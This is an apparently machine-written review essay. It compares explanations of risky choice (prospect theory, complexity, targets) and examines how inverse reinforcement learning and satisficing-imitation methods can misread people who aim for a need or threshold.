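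The 184 people in the main experiment undervalued likely gains and overvalued unlikely ones, a pattern that researchers usually attribute to probability weighting. The pattern reversed for losses. These deviations were about 97% as strong for mirrors as for lotteries, and apparent loss aversion was about 80% as strong. People who made larger errors with mirrors also tended to show stronger patterns with lotteries (correlation 0.62). Oprea concludes that these patterns are largely mistakes people make when an option is hard to value, and are weak evidence about their attitudes to risk.

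In 2025, Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu disputed this conclusion in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment*. They found that 75% of the participants made errors on the comprehension questions, and that the similarity between lotteries and mirrors came from this group. These participants also valued a plainly better option below a worse one 5 to 10 times as often as people in earlier studies, which violates a basic rule of consistent choice. Simonsohn wrote on the blog Data Colada that the experiment had confused many participants.

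In a reply, Oprea argued that the critics had overestimated the confusion and relied too much on medians. Even among participants who had answered the comprehension questions correctly, errors in valuing the mirrors were clearly skewed towards the patterns of prospect theory.

The critics' objection is serious, because a person who mistakes a mirror for a lottery may be expressing a genuine attitude to risk. But if the errors remain among people who understood the task, complexity must explain at least some of them. Such errors could also affect real choices between lotteries, so the finding doesn't make prospect theory a worse description of what people do.

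The same method could help test for targets. A tenant who needs 20 dollars should prefer the mirror that pays 22.50 to its lottery, which covers the rent only 90% of the time. If only 75 of the boxes contain 25 dollars, the mirror pays 18.75, so the tenant should prefer the lottery. Mirrors of Zeisberger's gambles would also be useful. The mirror of LOW pays about 2.13 euros and the mirror of HIGH pays about 3.63, and neither can lose money. If people who understood this still preferred LOW, they would probably be counting winning outcomes as a shortcut, since they would have no loss to avoid.

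### What happens when the target moves

Noisy perception and complexity both depend on the gamble itself, so neither explains why people would choose differently when only the target changes. In Aristidou and colleagues' charity experiment, for example, a higher threshold shifted students' choices towards securities that could reach it, even though it made the securities no harder to understand and their payoffs no harder to perceive. BEAST would not predict this shift either, unless its sign tool compared payoffs with the threshold instead of zero.

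| Explanation | What it explains | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Concave utility over wealth | Caution about large risks, and efforts to reach a threshold that pays money | Caution about small bets, and goals with no material reward |
| Prospect theory | Caution about small bets, and greater risk taking below a goal if the goal is the reference point | A jump in satisfaction at a goal, and the preference for LOW unless the value curve is very steep at zero |
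| Noisy perception | Caution about small gains, and inconsistent choices | The importance of zero, and shifts when only the target changes |
| Complexity | Errors in riskless tasks, and some effects of presentation | Shifts when only the target changes |
| Targets | Shifts when the target changes, and bunching at round numbers | Errors in riskless tasks, and different choices when only the currency unit changes |

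Prospect theory is the strongest rival because its reference point can move to a new goal. Researchers need evidence of a jump in value at the goal to favour a target-based explanation over prospect theory. Ordinary utility can also explain the shift when reaching the threshold earns money, as it does in most of the experiments with earnings requirements.

### Mixtures of people

*To each their own theory*, a study of individual differences in risky choice, notes that researchers have proposed at least 65 competing theories. Different theories may fit different people, with some aiming for targets and others maximizing a smooth utility function. Such a mixture is hard to detect from a group average.

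When LOW was less likely to lose, 69% of Zeisberger's students chose it, but that share doesn't show how many cared only about avoiding a loss. It could be 42% of them, if the rest chose LOW about 46% of the time, as students did on average when both gambles were equally likely to lose. It could also be none of them, if every student had a mild preference for winning and a 69% chance of choosing LOW. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to offer each student several similar pairs. In the first case, some students would choose the gamble less likely to lose every time.

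Peterson and colleagues' mixture of theories combines utility functions according to the problem, not the person, so it does not settle this question. When they adjusted the model to individual participants, it predicted new choices somewhat better than prospect theory, with a mean squared error of 0.058 compared with 0.063. That shows the model is useful for predicting individuals' choices, but not that any participant has a target.

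Oprea's participants also differed from one another. About 59% showed the patterns of prospect theory at least as strongly in mirrors as in lotteries, while 14% showed them only in lotteries, as a theory of risk preferences would predict. Another 22% showed them in both, but more strongly in lotteries. If the critics are right about the confusion, some people in the largest group may belong in one of the others.

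However, people may not fall into a few types. In Erev and colleagues' data, a student's loss aversion barely correlated (0.07) with how cautious the same student was in a game with a small chance of a large prize. Overweighting rare events was unrelated to the Allais pattern. Someone who wants to avoid a loss in one problem may therefore behave like an expected utility maximizer in another.

The studies by Erev and colleagues and by Peterson and colleagues varied the gambles but gave participants no outside need to meet. Researchers could find out who responds to targets by having each person choose between the same gambles many times while varying how much that person needs.

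## What a learner gets wrong when it assumes one fixed utility function

A system that learns from behaviour usually observes a person's choices but not their needs. It also usually assumes that one fixed utility or reward function explains all of those choices. If the person is trying to reach a target, that assumption can fail in several ways, and three choices show most of them.

### Three choices

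A woman needs 100 dollars by Friday and for now has no use for more, so she chooses whichever option is more likely to get her at least that much. The following week she needs 150.

| Her need | Sure sum | Gamble | She takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 50% chance of 120, otherwise 0 | The gamble |
| 100 | 100 | 50% chance of 60, 50% chance of 200 | The sure sum |
| 150 | 120 | 50% chance of 160, otherwise 0 | The gamble |

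Suppose a system that doesn't know her need tries to explain the first two choices with a power function, $U(x) = x^a$. The first choice requires

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 120^a > 90^a, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \left(\tfrac{4}{3}\right)^a > 2,$$

which holds only if $a$ is above about 2.41. Logarithmic utility and negative powers can't explain this choice, because they make an outcome of nothing infinitely bad. The second choice requires a negative power below about −0.51 (with utility $-x^a$, so that more money is still better). No single power fits both.

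Other curves that bend only one way also fail. The first gamble pays 60 dollars on average, so nobody with a concave utility function would prefer it to a sure 90. The second pays 130 on average, so nobody with a convex one would turn it down for a sure 100. Prospect theory with a reference point of 100 and the median parameter values from 1992 fits the second choice but predicts that she would take the sure 90 in the first.

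A more flexible system, which can learn any increasing function, can fit both choices with a step somewhere above 90 and no higher than 100. Suppose it places the step at 100. When her need rises to 150, the system still treats a sure 120 as certain success and the gamble on 160 as an even chance, so it predicts that she will take the sure sum. She gambles, because 120 is no longer enough. If the system had chosen for her, she would have lost her only chance of reaching 150.

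Seeing the third choice does not solve the problem, because no fixed increasing function fits both it and the second. Let $U(0) = 0$. The third choice implies that $U(160) > 2U(120)$. The second implies that $2U(100) > U(60) + U(200)$, and the right-hand side is at least $U(160)$. Together they give $U(100) > U(120)$. A system that could also learn decreasing functions would conclude that she prefers 100 dollars to 120.

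All three choices fit a utility function that depends on the payoff minus her need and has a step at zero. The system can't learn that function unless it is given her need or infers it.

### How a target gets misread

The system may mistake a target for noise. Suppose it assumes that she values every dollar equally and chooses by the Boltzmann formula, in which $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks the better option. Each of her first two choices then looks like a mistake that cost her 30 dollars on average. The probability of seeing both is

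$$\left(\frac{1}{1 + e^{30\beta}}\right)^2,$$

which is highest when $\beta$ is zero. The system concludes that she chooses at random, although she followed an exact rule. Letting it fit a power as well does not help. At every power, the utility she seems to lose on one choice outweighs any that she seems to gain on the other, so the best estimate of $\beta$ is still zero.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* surveys models that economists use to estimate preferences from sequences of choices. In these models, people choose optimally but look unpredictable because the analyst sees only part of what they see. Her need for 100 dollars is one such hidden fact. But the usual models treat the hidden part as a new random shock at each decision, whereas her need lasts all week and affects every choice in the same direction.

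The system may also replace many targets with one average curve. Suppose her need changes from week to week and is equally likely to be any sum between 0 and 200 dollars. If the system must choose for her without knowing the week's need, a straight-line utility function meets her need most often over many weeks. But in a week when she needs 100 dollars, the system takes a sure 90 over an even chance of 120, and she is certain to fall short.

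Even a system that finds the right threshold may keep it too long, as in the third choice. If it weights all past choices equally, it will keep the old threshold until the choices that contradict it outnumber those that support it. That would be far too slow for taxi drivers, whose reference points seem to adapt during a single shift.

A smooth utility function can also exaggerate how much someone wants more of something once they have enough. With logarithmic utility, going from 100 to 200 dollars is worth as much as going from 50 to 100. An assistant that assumed this would give up as much of the woman's free time for the second 100 dollars, which she has no use for, as for the last 50 dollars she needs. The system can also make the opposite mistake, such as assuming that the students Caplin and colleagues studied wanted no more than the sum at which they stopped searching.

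Finally, a system may mistake a low target for a lack of ability or interest. A student who needs 50% to pass a course and stops revising once that is safe may look incapable of getting 80%, or indifferent to the subject. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) describes a learning rule that illustrates this confusion. The rule multiplies each option's share of past trials by the amount by which its average payoff exceeds or falls short of an aspiration level.

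Suppose option A pays 6 on average and has been chosen in 80% of trials, while option B pays 8 and has been chosen in 20%. With an aspiration level of 5, A scores 0.8 × (6 − 5) = 0.8 and B scores 0.2 × (8 − 5) = 0.6, so the chooser stays with A. An observer who assumes that people maximize would infer that A is better or that the chooser can't tell the difference. With an aspiration level of 10, which neither option reaches, the scores are −3.2 and −0.4, and the chooser switches to B. B's score falls as its share of trials grows, and the chooser ends up choosing B two-thirds of the time and A one-third. The Boltzmann model explains that split with a $\beta$ of about 0.35, so an observer using it would mistake the effect of an overly high target for poor judgement.

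### Preferences and decision procedures

In several of these errors, the learner confuses what a person wants with how well they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a learner can't separate the two from behaviour alone. In their model, a planner turns a reward function into actions, and it includes the person's skill and all their biases. The learner sees only the actions and has to work out both the planner and the reward function.

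Any reward function can fit the observed actions if it is paired with a planner that ignores the reward and produces those actions. The woman may want 100 dollars and choose sensibly, or she may want nothing and act out of habit. She may enjoy making exactly the choices she made. She may also hate making them and always do what she hates most.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simple explanations does not rule out the last three, even though they are absurd. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward function. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, and the absurd ones contain hardly anything else, so they are among the simplest. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also adds almost nothing to the length of the program. An observer therefore can't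 use simplicity to tell whether a person is pursuing a goal well or pursuing its opposite badly.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation most of us would accept is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. Their proved results assume a reasonable programming language and an observer who already knows what the person would do in every situation, so collecting more behaviour would not help.

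The results do not imply that a target is a better or worse explanation than a curved utility function. If we assume that the woman usually picks the option that is best for her, the two explanations make different predictions, and we can use her choices to tell which is better. But we can't infer that assumption from her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and suggest that people can judge what others want because people share many of these assumptions.

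### Which wrong assumptions do little harm

Since a system has to assume something about the planner, we need to know how wrong the assumption can be. Skalse and Abate (2023) worked this out for the standard models of inverse reinforcement learning, given unlimited data and a finite number of situations. A system that assumes Boltzmann choice will still learn which actions are best, as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often. To correctly rank all the worse ways of behaving too, it can be wrong only about $\beta$. A system that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour has neither guarantee if that assumption is wrong.

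These results are encouraging for people with targets only if the reward function can express the target. Skalse and Abate assume people maximize a sum of rewards, one for each step. A system that records the woman's running total and her need can express her goal by giving a reward of 1 on Friday if she has enough and 0 otherwise. A system that records only what she earns each day can't, because the value of another 20 dollars depends on how much she already has.

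The guarantee also applies only to the environment in which the system observed the person. Skalse and Abate show that it can fail when the probabilities linking actions to outcomes change, even if the model of the person is correct. Suppose a system has learned that an even chance of 120 dollars or nothing is worth 0.5 to the woman. She might value 120 dollars at 1 and nothing at 0, but valuing 120 dollars at −9 and nothing at 10 also gives an average of 0.5. If the chance of winning rises to 60%, the gamble is worth 0.6 with the first pair of values and −1.4 with the second. Assuming that she never prefers less money rules out the second pair. That assumption would not have helped the system whose utility function had a step at 100, because that function was already increasing.

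Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, then asked how large the errors can be. They measured the difference between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank all ways of behaving in the same order, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. They found that if behaviour changes continuously with the reward, as it does in the Boltzmann model, even a tiny error in the observed behaviour can lead the learner to infer a reward function that is almost completely wrong.

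The simplest cause is a weak preference. People who slightly prefer one option behave almost like people who slightly prefer the other. Someone with a target has only weak preferences among options that meet it. If the woman needs 100 dollars, she may pick either when offered a sure 110 or a sure 130. If she takes the 130 in 55 out of 100 choices, a Boltzmann system with a $\beta$ of 1 infers that the 130 is worth 0.2 more to her than the 110. If she takes it 45 times, the system infers that it is worth 0.2 less. Excluding reward functions close to zero does not remove the general problem.

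A small mistake about people's patience can also cause large errors. Suppose a reward loses 10% of its value for each day of delay, so that 100 tomorrow is worth 90 today. Two people will behave identically if their reward functions differ only in that one gives 90 more today and 100 less tomorrow. A system that assumes a loss of only 5% a day will therefore infer the same reward function for both. But at 5%, the two functions differ in value by 5, or by 500 if the amounts are a hundred times larger, so the system must be badly wrong about at least one of the two people. Mistakes about the odds that people face have similar effects.

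These are worst-case results, and a system could do well for most reward functions and still fail the test. Skalse and Abate suggest that excluding some reward functions in advance might avoid the failures, as long as the true one remains. Neither paper analyses targets, but a system that allows only smooth curves that bend in one direction excludes the woman's true function from the start. Skalse and Abate also cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that mistakes about which options a person had can be catastrophic. Such mistakes are likely with satisficers, who may never have looked at the best option.

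### Learning the planner from data

Another approach is to learn the planner instead of assuming one. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with simulated people who moved around a 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares carried a positive or negative reward. Some planned optimally. Others were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations, or misjudged their chance of slipping. Each type also had a noisy version.

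To get around Armstrong and Mindermann's result, the researchers assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. They also assumed either that the system knows what the person wants in some of the tasks, or that the person is close to optimal. They then measured how much of the available reward an optimal planner would collect if it relied on the system's inferences.

| How the system modelled the planner | Average share of available reward |
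|---|---|
| Assumed it was optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumed Boltzmann choice | 79.7% |
| Learned it from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned it together with the rewards, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learned it together with the rewards, without that start | 2.6% |

Learning the planner helped, but the last row shows how much depended on the assumption that people are nearly optimal. The neural network that represented the planner was also imprecise. When the simulated person was optimal, the learned planners achieved about 87%, compared with 98.1% for an exact model of planning. But the exact model achieved only 8.7% when the person was noisily rational.

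None of the simulated people had a target. Rewards in this set-up belong to squares, so if a person stopped caring after collecting enough, the system could explain this only as a quirk in how the person plans. An assistant that tried to correct for the quirk would keep collecting rewards the person no longer wanted.

Missing a target is also weak evidence about what someone wants. Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month early and still misses the deadline. The student wanted to meet the deadline but misjudged how long the work would take. A system with an accurate model of how people plan could infer this. It could learn that model by observing people work towards a known total, as in the experiments with earnings requirements, before observing them with targets of their own. This works only if people plan the same way in both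 settings.

The choice of planner also affects how well a learner predicts real people's actions. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, studied 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking cars on a simulated highway. Standard methods assume that people consider all future rewards. Kim and colleagues instead let how far ahead people look vary with the situation, which raised the share of actions predicted correctly from 54.9% to 64.7% for crossing and from 62.9% to 71.8% for overtaking.

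The inferred reward function was consistent with the one from the standard method, so the improvement came mainly from modeling planning better. But the effect of a target could still be mistaken for an effect of planning. For instance, the pedestrians had 30 seconds to cross, and someone who behaves differently as time runs out may be planning less far ahead or trying to beat the limit.

### People who are still learning

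People may also be unsure what they want or how to get it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what a system can infer from someone who starts out making poor choices and improves. It first assumes only that the person has no regret in the long run, meaning that their average loss compared with always taking the best option shrinks towards zero.

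When a person takes the same option every time, a system can do nearly as well as they do by copying their last choice, but it can't learn how strongly they prefer one option to another. They may value only that option, or they may value all the options equally. The same ambiguity arises when a person with a target always picks the same satisfactory option.

The system can learn more if the person makes informative mistakes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also considered people whose estimates of the rewards become accurate over time and who choose by the Boltzmann formula with a known $\beta$. A system can then work backwards from how often they choose each option, as in the example of the two sure sums. The method's average error shrinks with more data, provided the person learns fast enough.

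Both sets of results assume that the true reward function never changes, so they do not apply when a person's target moves. In DellaVigna and LiCalzi's model, a person chooses a safe lottery while their target is low and a risky one once it has risen. A system that assumes people learn would treat the early choices as mistakes, although they were the best ones for the target at the time. If the target later fell, the system would wrongly predict that the person would keep choosing the risky lottery.

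### Data that would settle it

The clearest test is to change the need and keep the options the same. Suppose the woman can always choose between a sure $120 and an even chance of $160 or nothing.

| Her need | Chance that the sure sum is enough | Chance that the gamble is enough | What she takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 50% | The sure sum |
| 150 | 0% | 50% | The gamble |
| 170 | 0% | 0% | Either |

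Someone with a fixed utility function over money makes the same choice each time. Prospect theory predicts that she takes the sure sum in all three cases, if the need is the reference point and the parameters take their 1992 median values. A switch at 150 would therefore be evidence against both. The test requires that the higher need not also make her poorer, and Aristidou and colleagues' charity experiment met this condition.

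When researchers can't change the need, they can vary the options around a suspected threshold. The woman's first two choices show that her threshold is above 90 and no higher than 100. Offering her a sure 95 or an even chance of 120 would halve that range, and four such questions would narrow it to less than a dollar if she answered consistently. Doubling the prize, as with the tenant who was short of the rent, would then help distinguish a fixed threshold from power utility.

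One way to find out whether a person wants more money than she needs is to ask whether she would work for it. If she needs 100 dollars, she might work an extra hour to get 100 instead of 70, but not to get 130 instead of 100. Comparing the two answers accounts for her dislike of the work, because both offers pay 30 dollars for the same hour. A smooth concave utility function could also produce this pattern, so it would help to ask again when she needs 130 dollars and see whether her answers change.

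Observing her in several contexts helps if she plans in roughly the same way in all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann note that when people choose optimally, watching them in enough different environments can reveal rewards that a single environment leaves ambiguous. This may not work when the learner doesn't know how people plan. But if she takes on extra work, sells a bicycle and turns down a bet in the same week, and 100 dollars makes the difference each time, a real need is more likely than a shortcut prompted by how one choice was presented.

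Often the easiest method is to ask her how much she needs, when, and whether more would be useful. Her answer can reveal a new need before her choices do. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that what people report about their own values can depend on the order of the questions, and the students in Berninghaus and colleagues' experiment often lowered their stated aspirations when they found them out of reach. The learner can check her answer by offering her one choice. If she says she needs 150 dollars, she should prefer an even chance of 160 to a sure 120.

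## Algorithms that learn risk attitudes or acceptable levels from demonstrations

Most inverse reinforcement learning methods assume that people try to maximize their average total reward, so they cannot represent caution, gambling or a target. Several recent methods relax this assumption. Some infer a person's attitude to risk, others infer limits the person keeps to, and one treats the person's behaviour as good enough instead of optimal. To help someone who has a target, a method should be able to represent a threshold that can change with circumstances, and to report how uncertain its estimate of that threshold is.

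### The utility of total earnings

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, assume that a person collects rewards over $H$ steps and maximizes the expected utility of the total,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[U\left(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h\right)\right],$$

where $r_h$ is the reward at step $h$. The reward describes the task, and the utility function $U$ describes the person's attitude to risk. If $U$ is a straight line, the model reduces to ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

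Because the utility applies to the total, the best action can depend on what the person has already earned. Suppose someone with square-root utility can take a sure 50 euros or an even chance of 150 euros or nothing. If they have earned nothing, the sure sum has a utility of about 7.1 and the gamble an expected utility of about 6.1, so they take the sure sum. If they have already earned 1,000 euros, the utilities of the resulting totals are about 32.4 for the sure sum and 32.8 for the gamble, so they gamble. Standard models let actions depend only on the current situation, so they cannot represent this switch.

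Lazzati and Metelli solve the problem by adding the running total of rewards to the state (the description of the situation). In this enlarged version, the person receives nothing until the last step and then receives $U$ of the total, so ordinary planning methods work again. The number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the number of steps, so the algorithms round rewards to a grid. A learner can only keep a running total if it knows the reward at each step, so Lazzati and Metelli take the reward as known and infer only the utility.

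### Why one environment is not enough

Observed behaviour usually fits many utility functions. If a person with no earnings takes the sure 50 euros, we learn only that $U(50)$ is at least half of $U(150)$, counting $U(0)$ as zero. Square-root utility satisfies this condition, but so does a curve that rises steeply up to 50 euros and is almost flat afterwards, which approximates having a target of 50 euros.

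As with the tenant who was short of the rent, doubling the prize or raising the chance of winning to 80% would distinguish the two curves. Lazzati and Metelli prove that two utility functions can both fit a person's behaviour in one environment but share no best course of action once the odds or the rewards change. Even in the original environment, nearly optimal behaviour under one function can be far from optimal under the other. An observer can learn nothing about $U$ from behaviour in an environment without chance, because every increasing function ranks guaranteed totals in the same order.

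Observing the same person in several environments narrows the set of possible utility functions, because the true one must fit the person's behavior in all of them. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the function is unique under the ideal condition that the learner knows every deterministic optimal policy for every possible combination of odds and rewards, in environments with at least three states, two actions and two steps.

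A simple case shows why such data would be enough. Suppose we could raise the chance of winning 5,000 euros until the gamble and a sure 50 euros were both optimal. If this happened at 10%, $U(50)$ would be 10% of $U(5{,}000)$, and repeating this for other sums would trace the whole curve. Nobody can collect data for every environment, so some ambiguity remains.

### What 15 people did with their earnings

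Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their lab how they would act in an imaginary game with four levels. Players start at the Medium level and take five actions, and each action pays an amount that depends on the level.

| Action | Low | Medium | High | Top | Effect on the level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | €0 | €30 | €100 | €500 | None |
| Climb | €0 | €0 | €0 | €0 | 1 in 3 chance of moving up |
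| Cash in | €0 | €60 | €200 | €1,000 | 1 in 5 chance of moving down |

The participants said what they would do at various levels, steps and past earnings. Ten of the 15 changed their action in at least one situation when only their past earnings changed. If these answers were deliberate, they count against both linear and exponential utility, under which past earnings don't affect later choices. They fit both a target and the square-root curve, so they don't show that anyone had a target. Some of the changes may have been slips, since each person answered more than 30 similar questions.

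Lazzati and Metelli then compared several utility functions. For each function, they measured how much expected utility each person's plan lost relative to the best plan under that function. The average loss was 13% for square-root utility, 28% for linear (risk-neutral) utility and 45% when utility was money squared. They conclude that square-root utility represents the participants better than the risk-neutral model does.

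However, the measure is biased towards concave functions. A plan that always earned 28% less than the best one would lose 28% under a linear function, about 15% under the square root and about 48% under the square. These figures are close to the ones in the experiment, so the ranking is weak evidence about the participants' attitudes to risk. Two participants lost at most 1% under every function, so we cannot tell from their answers whether they were cautious or adventurous.

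The participants also answered eight direct questions about what chance of winning 5,000 euros they would find as good as a given sure sum. The utility curves drawn from each person's answers fitted their plans less well than the common square-root curve, with an average loss of 22%. The bias towards concave functions may have affected this comparison too. Lazzati and Metelli suggest that people cannot apply the attitude they express in a single choice to a sequence of five, and that the square root may suit this game by chance.

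### Fitting a target with a steep curve

The model assumes that utility is continuous and always rises at least a little, whereas a target produces a jump with flat stretches on either side. A steep slope can approximate a jump, but when the algorithms have to consider many possible utility functions, the number of demonstrations their guarantees require grows with the square of the steepest slope allowed. Suppose utility climbs from almost nothing to almost its maximum between 95 and 100 dollars. Narrowing that range to 2.50 dollars doubles the slope and roughly quadruples the number of demonstrations required. The guarantees do not cover a true jump, because its slope is infinite.

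One of the two algorithms allows utility functions with flat stretches. A function it fitted to one participant was flat between 1,000 and 3,000 euros, as if the participant had no use for more than 1,000 until they could have more than 3,000. But Lazzati and Metelli observed that participant in only one environment, and many other utility functions would also fit their choices there, so we should not read the flat stretch as a target.

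The assumption that utility stays the same across environments is a bigger obstacle. Combining environments narrows the set of possible utility functions only if the same function applies in all of them. When a woman's need rises from 100 to 150 dollars, as in the previous section, no increasing function of money fits her choices in both weeks. The algorithms measure how poorly a function fits, so they could at least detect that something had changed, but they couldn't identify what it was.

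A system that only imitates someone does not need to learn their utility function. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, train an imitator to reproduce the whole distribution of a person's total rewards, again with known rewards. The simpler of their two main algorithms counts how often the person took each action, given the situation and the rounded running total of rewards, and copies those frequencies. It can reproduce the behaviour of someone with a target without estimating the target.

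The imitator may still miss the target by a little. The algorithm's guarantee concerns the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the outcomes of one distribution would have to move, on average, to turn it into the other. If a woman who needs 100 dollars always ends up with exactly 100 and the imitator always ends up with 99, the distance is only 1, but the imitator fails every time. A stricter measure, total variation, treats these distributions as completely different. But in the worst case, getting close by this measure takes exponentially many demonstrations. With 11 states and seven steps, even 999,999 may not be enough.

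### Treating demonstrations as acceptable

In *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025) start from Simon's idea that people often settle for what is good enough. They assume that a demonstration was acceptable to the person who gave it, meaning that its cost was below some aspiration level. The level can vary between demonstrations, for example as the person gains skill or gets tired. The aspiration levels are hidden, and the researchers' "aim is not to learn them explicitly".

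Instead, they train the imitator to do better than the demonstration on every feature that might matter. In a simulated moon landing, these features include the craft's distance from the landing pad and its rotation speed. If the imitator lands closer and rotates more slowly, its landing is better than the demonstration however the person weighs the two, so it must also be acceptable.

The training loss, called subdominance, measures how far the imitator is from this goal. For an attempt $\xi$ and a demonstration $\tilde{\xi}$, it is

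$$\sum_k \max\left\{0,\ \alpha_k\big(f_k(\xi) - f_k(\tilde{\xi})\big) + 1\right\},$$

where $f_k$ is the amount of feature $k$ (less is better) and $\alpha_k$ sets the margin by which the imitator has to win. Suppose both margins are 2 units, so each $\alpha_k$ is 0.5, and the demonstration landed 4 units from the pad with a rotation of 2. An imitator that lands 1 unit away with a rotation of 3 has a loss of 0 for distance and 1.5 for rotation. Landing even closer would not help, because a lead on one feature cannot make up for a deficit on another. The loss reaches zero only when the imitator is at least 2 units better on both.

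Training minimizes the average loss over all the demonstrations. Demonstrations that the imitator already beats by the full margin add nothing to this loss, so the better demonstrations have the most influence.

Shah, Agadakos and colleagues prove that if the loss is zero, the imitator's behaviour is acceptable to the person who gave the demonstration. The proof assumes that the features include everything the person cares about, that more of a feature is never better, and that the total cost is a weighted sum of the features or of increasing functions of them. They also prove that if the imitator fails to clear the margin on at least one feature for 20 of 100 demonstrations, its behaviour should on average be acceptable for at least 80% of new ones. This result assumes that the demonstrations are independent draws from the same source and that the features meet a technical condition. The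 guarantee therefore allows aspirations to vary within a group of demonstrations, but it no longer applies if people's standards later rise.

### How well focused satisficing worked

The researchers tested several versions of focused satisficing on simulated control tasks. In the moon-landing task with human demonstrations, the players scored 173 on average, and the online version, which practises in the simulator, scored 193. Five standard imitation methods all scored below zero. The other four versions of focused satisficing scored only −487 to 6, so the success depended on the details of training.

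For the tasks with computer-generated demonstrations, they also measured how often the imitator was at least as good as a demonstration on every feature, divided by how often one demonstration met this standard against another. A value above 1 means the imitator met it more often than a typical demonstration did.

| Task | Online focused satisficing | Best standard method |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 2.64 | 2.24 (GAIL) |
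| Moon landing | 1.03 | 0.02 (AIRL) |
| Hopper | 1.63 | 6.40 (GAIL) |
| Half-cheetah | 1.93 | 3.99 (GAIL) |
| Walker | 1.44 | 8.73 (behavioural cloning) |

GAIL trains an imitator until a classifier can hardly tell its actions from the demonstrator's. AIRL trains in a similar way but also infers a reward function, and behavioural cloning predicts the demonstrator's next action. GAIL did much better than focused satisficing on two simulated robots, the hopper and the half-cheetah, but scored zero on the moon landing and the walker. The online version of focused satisficing was more consistent, with a value above 1 on all five tasks, though a standard method beat it on three. Nobody asked the human players whether they found the imitator's landings acceptable, which would have been a more direct test.

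The method also sets a higher standard than necessary, because it never estimates the person's aspiration level. If a player would accept any landing within 10 units of the pad and lands 4 units away, a landing at 6 is acceptable, but the loss counts it as a failure. This is harmless when the person gives up nothing for a better result. But an assistant that earned money on the woman's behalf would try to beat her best weeks instead of stopping at 100 dollars, even if that was all she needed and she would rather have had the time.

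### Learning limits separately from rewards

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning does try to learn a limit. It assumes that a person maximizes a reward while keeping some cost within bounds:

$$\text{maximize } \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le \epsilon.$$

With a hard constraint, the person never incurs more than the minimum cost. A soft constraint lets them exceed the limit $\epsilon$ sometimes, as long as their average cost stays within it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) explains that different combinations of rewards and constraints can produce the same behaviour. Most methods therefore take the reward as known and infer only the constraint.

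They do so in alternating steps. The survey's example is a grid in which an expert walks from a start to a goal. The algorithm first finds the shortest path without constraints. If the expert took a detour, the algorithm infers that the squares the expert avoided are forbidden, and finds the shortest path around them. It repeats this until its path matches the expert's.

We can write a need as a constraint of this kind. The cost is 1 if a person ends the week with less than 100 dollars and 0 otherwise, so the expected cost is the chance of falling short, and $\epsilon$ is the highest such chance the person will accept. Among options within that limit, more money is still better. If $\epsilon$ is 5%, this person prefers a 97% chance of 300 dollars to a sure 110, whereas someone who cares only about reaching 100 takes the sure 110. The constraint may better describe people who have a bill to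 pay but can also use any money left over. However, it can't rank options that all break the limit, such as a sure 90 dollars and an even chance of 120, even though only the gamble can reach 100.

The limit is often assumed rather than learned. Doubling every cost and the limit $\epsilon$ leaves the constraint unchanged, so behaviour cannot determine both the scale of the costs and $\epsilon$. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025), the user sets the limit and the algorithm learns the costs. That works when the scale of the costs is arbitrary. But if the cost is a sum of money, setting the limit by hand means assuming the target that the algorithm was supposed to learn.

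Limits can depend on context. Liu, Xu and colleagues give the example of the gap a driver leaves when merging onto a motorway, which can be small in slow, heavy traffic and should be larger in bad weather. A learner can represent this if its data include the speed, the traffic and the weather. A record of choices seldom contains the equivalent data for a personal need, such as the date the rent is due.

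Some methods, including the Bayesian and confidence-aware versions listed in the survey, also estimate their uncertainty. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) represents the unknown constraint as a probability distribution over functions and samples from it to find situations where a new demonstration would be informative. A similar procedure could choose the gamble that would best narrow down a person's target.

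*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) combines expected reward and estimated safety in a single score for each action. A large enough reward could presumably outweigh some danger, which would not be possible under a strict safety limit.

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, learn constraints without examples of unsafe behaviour. Their method learns how the system responds to actions near the demonstrations, then generates similar behaviour that would have earned more reward. If the expert passed up that reward, the method treats the alternative as a likely violation of an unknown constraint. This inference assumes that the expert is locally optimal, so it would be unreliable for an expert who satisfices.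 A taxi driver who goes home after reaching a target of 200 dollars also passes up reward, and the method could wrongly infer that a constraint prevented the driver from continuing.

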